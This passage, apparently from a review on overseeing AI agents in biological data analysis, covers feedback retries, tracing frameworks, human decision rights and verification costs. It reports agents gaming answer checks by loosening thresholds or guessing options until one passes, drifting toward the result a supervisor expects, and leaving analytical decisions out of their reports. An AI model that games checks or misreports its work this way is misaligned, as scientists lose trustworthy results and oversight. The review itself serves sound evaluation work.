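An error message shows an agent only that its code failed to run. When Zhou and colleagues let models that wrote free-form code debug their crashes up to three times, 61 more runs finished, but 39 of those were silent failures. The silent failure rate rose from 16% to about 40% of all runs. Among the outputs that looked correct, the share that was wrong rose from 75% to nearly 90%.

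Feedback on the answer itself works better. In a second version of OmicsBench, Shaked and Nagisetty told an agent when its answer had scored below 0.7 and let it try again, up to three attempts in total. Average scores rose by 0.09 to 0.13 across the 12 models, to between 0.54 and 0.67. The first retry helped more than the second. Even so, only 22% to 34% of subtasks reached 0.7 within three attempts, compared with 15% to 24% on the first. (These shares leave out multiple-choice questions, on which agents tended to guess until they ran out of options.)

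Shaked and Nagisetty call the gain an upper bound on how much feedback helps agents recover. An agent told that its answer failed can try other answers until one passes, without correcting the analysis. It might loosen a threshold until its gene list passes, or submit small variations of the same list. On a question with four options, three different random guesses include the right answer 75% of the time.

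Keeping only the best attempt's score adds to the problem. If an agent's scores on a failed request varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of three independent attempts would average about 0.085 higher than a single attempt, without the agent learning anything. Shaked and Nagisetty suggest comparing the gains from retries with and without feedback, which would separate the effect of correction from that of luck.

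In new research, where there is no answer key, an agent retries because a supervisor thinks the result looks wrong or because a harness treats an empty gene list as a failure. An agent that keeps adjusting its analysis until the supervisor is satisfied may arrive at the result the supervisor expected. Feedback that identifies a faulty step, such as a join that dropped 3,000 genes, lets the agent correct the error without telling it which biological result to produce.

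### From a claim back to a decision

Tracing makes such specific feedback possible. Ang and colleagues propose THREAD-Bio, a reporting framework that links the biological question to the final claim through the data, the agent's decisions, the output, the checks and the people who approved the work. It does not require access to the model's private reasoning. The table uses illustrative entries to apply the idea to the claim that dexamethasone raises *CRISPLD2* activity 6.5-fold in airway muscle.

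| Part of the record | Entry for the airway study | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Question and design | Treated and untreated cells from each of four donors | A test that ignores the donors |
| Data and references | Sample sheet, genome version and annotation file | Annotation for a different genome version |
| Actions and decisions | The line that sets the reference group, plus all failed attempts | A reversed comparison or a dropped sample |
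| Output and checks | Average levels of 7.89 and 51.17, and the type of logarithm | A fold change on the wrong scale |
| Evidence for and against | The separate laboratory measurement of the gene's RNA | A claim that the laboratory result contradicts |
| Approval | The person who accepted the statistical model and the claim | A changed setting that nobody reviewed |

The record lets readers find these errors, but only if they can recognize them. For example, an entry that gives the background set as "all human genes" will look correct to anyone who doesn't know why that is wrong. Ang and colleagues present THREAD-Bio as a proposal, not an established standard, and their review does not test whether it helps people find errors.

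Kosmos already provides such links, yet experts rejected about a fifth of the statements they checked, so a working link doesn't guarantee that the linked claim is true. It mainly saves the reviewer from searching all the code for the relevant lines.

Links from claims to code can also miss decisions that the report never mentions. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) start from the code instead, using language models to find each analytical decision and match it to the sentences that describe it. They applied this system to 204 of the soccer analyses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced for Bertran and colleagues, and to 19 by human teams. About 7% to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the text. With nearly 18 decisions per analysis, a typical analysis had more than one unreported decision.

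Of those decisions, the method for calculating standard errors mattered most, accounting for about 11% of the variation in whether the agents' analyses supported the hypothesis. The soccer data contain repeated observations of the same players and referees, so this decision resembles choosing whether to treat cells or donors as independent. A reader who checks the standard-error method first would examine the decision most likely to change the conclusion.

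### Where people approve the work

Human approval often comes before and after the analysis but not during it. In Robin, scientists chose which drugs to test, did the experiments, and told Finch what type of analysis to run. Finch itself then set the boundaries between cells and debris. When *Nature* published the system in May 2026, Nature Asia reported its developers' assurance that a scientist would always be in the loop. That scientist could reject an implausible drug but might never see the choice that turned a 1.75-fold effect into a 7.5-fold one.

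Ang and colleagues would instead give each project a profile of decision rights, stating what the agent may decide about data, methods, settings, statistics and interpretation. The agent might be able to change a statistical model but not be allowed to. It could make routine repairs alone but would have to stop before any change that amounts to a scientific decision. Stronger claims would need stricter checks before a person approved them.

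Balaji and colleagues have people decide questions that their system cannot settle from the evidence, such as whether two decisions are really the same. The display shows reviewers which decisions contribute to disagreement but hides the direction in which each option moves the result, so they can't pick the option that favors their hypothesis. The same precaution would suit a biologist who has to approve an agent's sample filter.

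Auslander (2026) gives stricter advice in *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, published in *PLOS Computational Biology*. Auslander says researchers should choose the statistical test themselves before the analysis, because a model makes it too easy to keep trying alternatives until one gives a significant result. They should also verify every line of AI-written code, use such code only for problems they could have solved without AI, and keep control of scientific judgment, especially when using agents. Auslander does recommend AI for writing extra tests, including ones for mismatched sample labels, failed gene-name conversions and inconsistent genome versions.

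These rules appeared in October 2026 as a Perspective, the journal's format for opinion, and Auslander gives no data on whether following them reduces errors. They would prohibit much of what people now use agents for, since an agent such as Finch picks its own tests. Verifying every line is realistic for a 200-line script, but hardly for an average Kosmos run. *Ten simple rules for building a collaborative coding culture* similarly recommends that experienced programmers in a laboratory check AI-written code, though its authors disagreed about whether to use such tools in teaching.

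### What each practice costs

| Practice | Status | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Tested on agents, mostly outside biology | About $1.68 and 15 minutes per run in Miao and colleagues' study |
| Consensus | Used by Robin, with little testing of its accuracy | Eight to ten runs |
| Reanalysis by another person | Tested on an agent in Robin's experiments; well established for human work | Expert time, from hours to over a thousand hours in the Duke case |
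| Established tools | Tested on agents in biology, with no clear gain in accuracy | No figure |
| Tested modules only | Tested on agents in Earth science | Expert time to build and check the modules |
| Plan fixed in advance | Tested on agents, with mixed results | Expert time before the analysis |
| Retries with feedback on the answer | Tested on agents in biology | Up to three times as many attempts, plus an answer key |
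| Decisions matched to code and text | Tested on agents' analyses of soccer data | Model calls and a person's review |
| THREAD-Bio and decision rights | Only recommended | No figure |
| Verification of every line | Only recommended for agents' code | About 140 hours for an average Kosmos run, at 300 lines an hour |

The money and time needed to repeat an analysis depend heavily on its length. Ten runs at $1.68 each cost less than $17, but ten attempts at a BixBench3 task would take 68 hours of agent time. An expert might need far less time to check the sample sheet, the reference group and the unit of analysis, where ten runs are also most likely to share a mistake.
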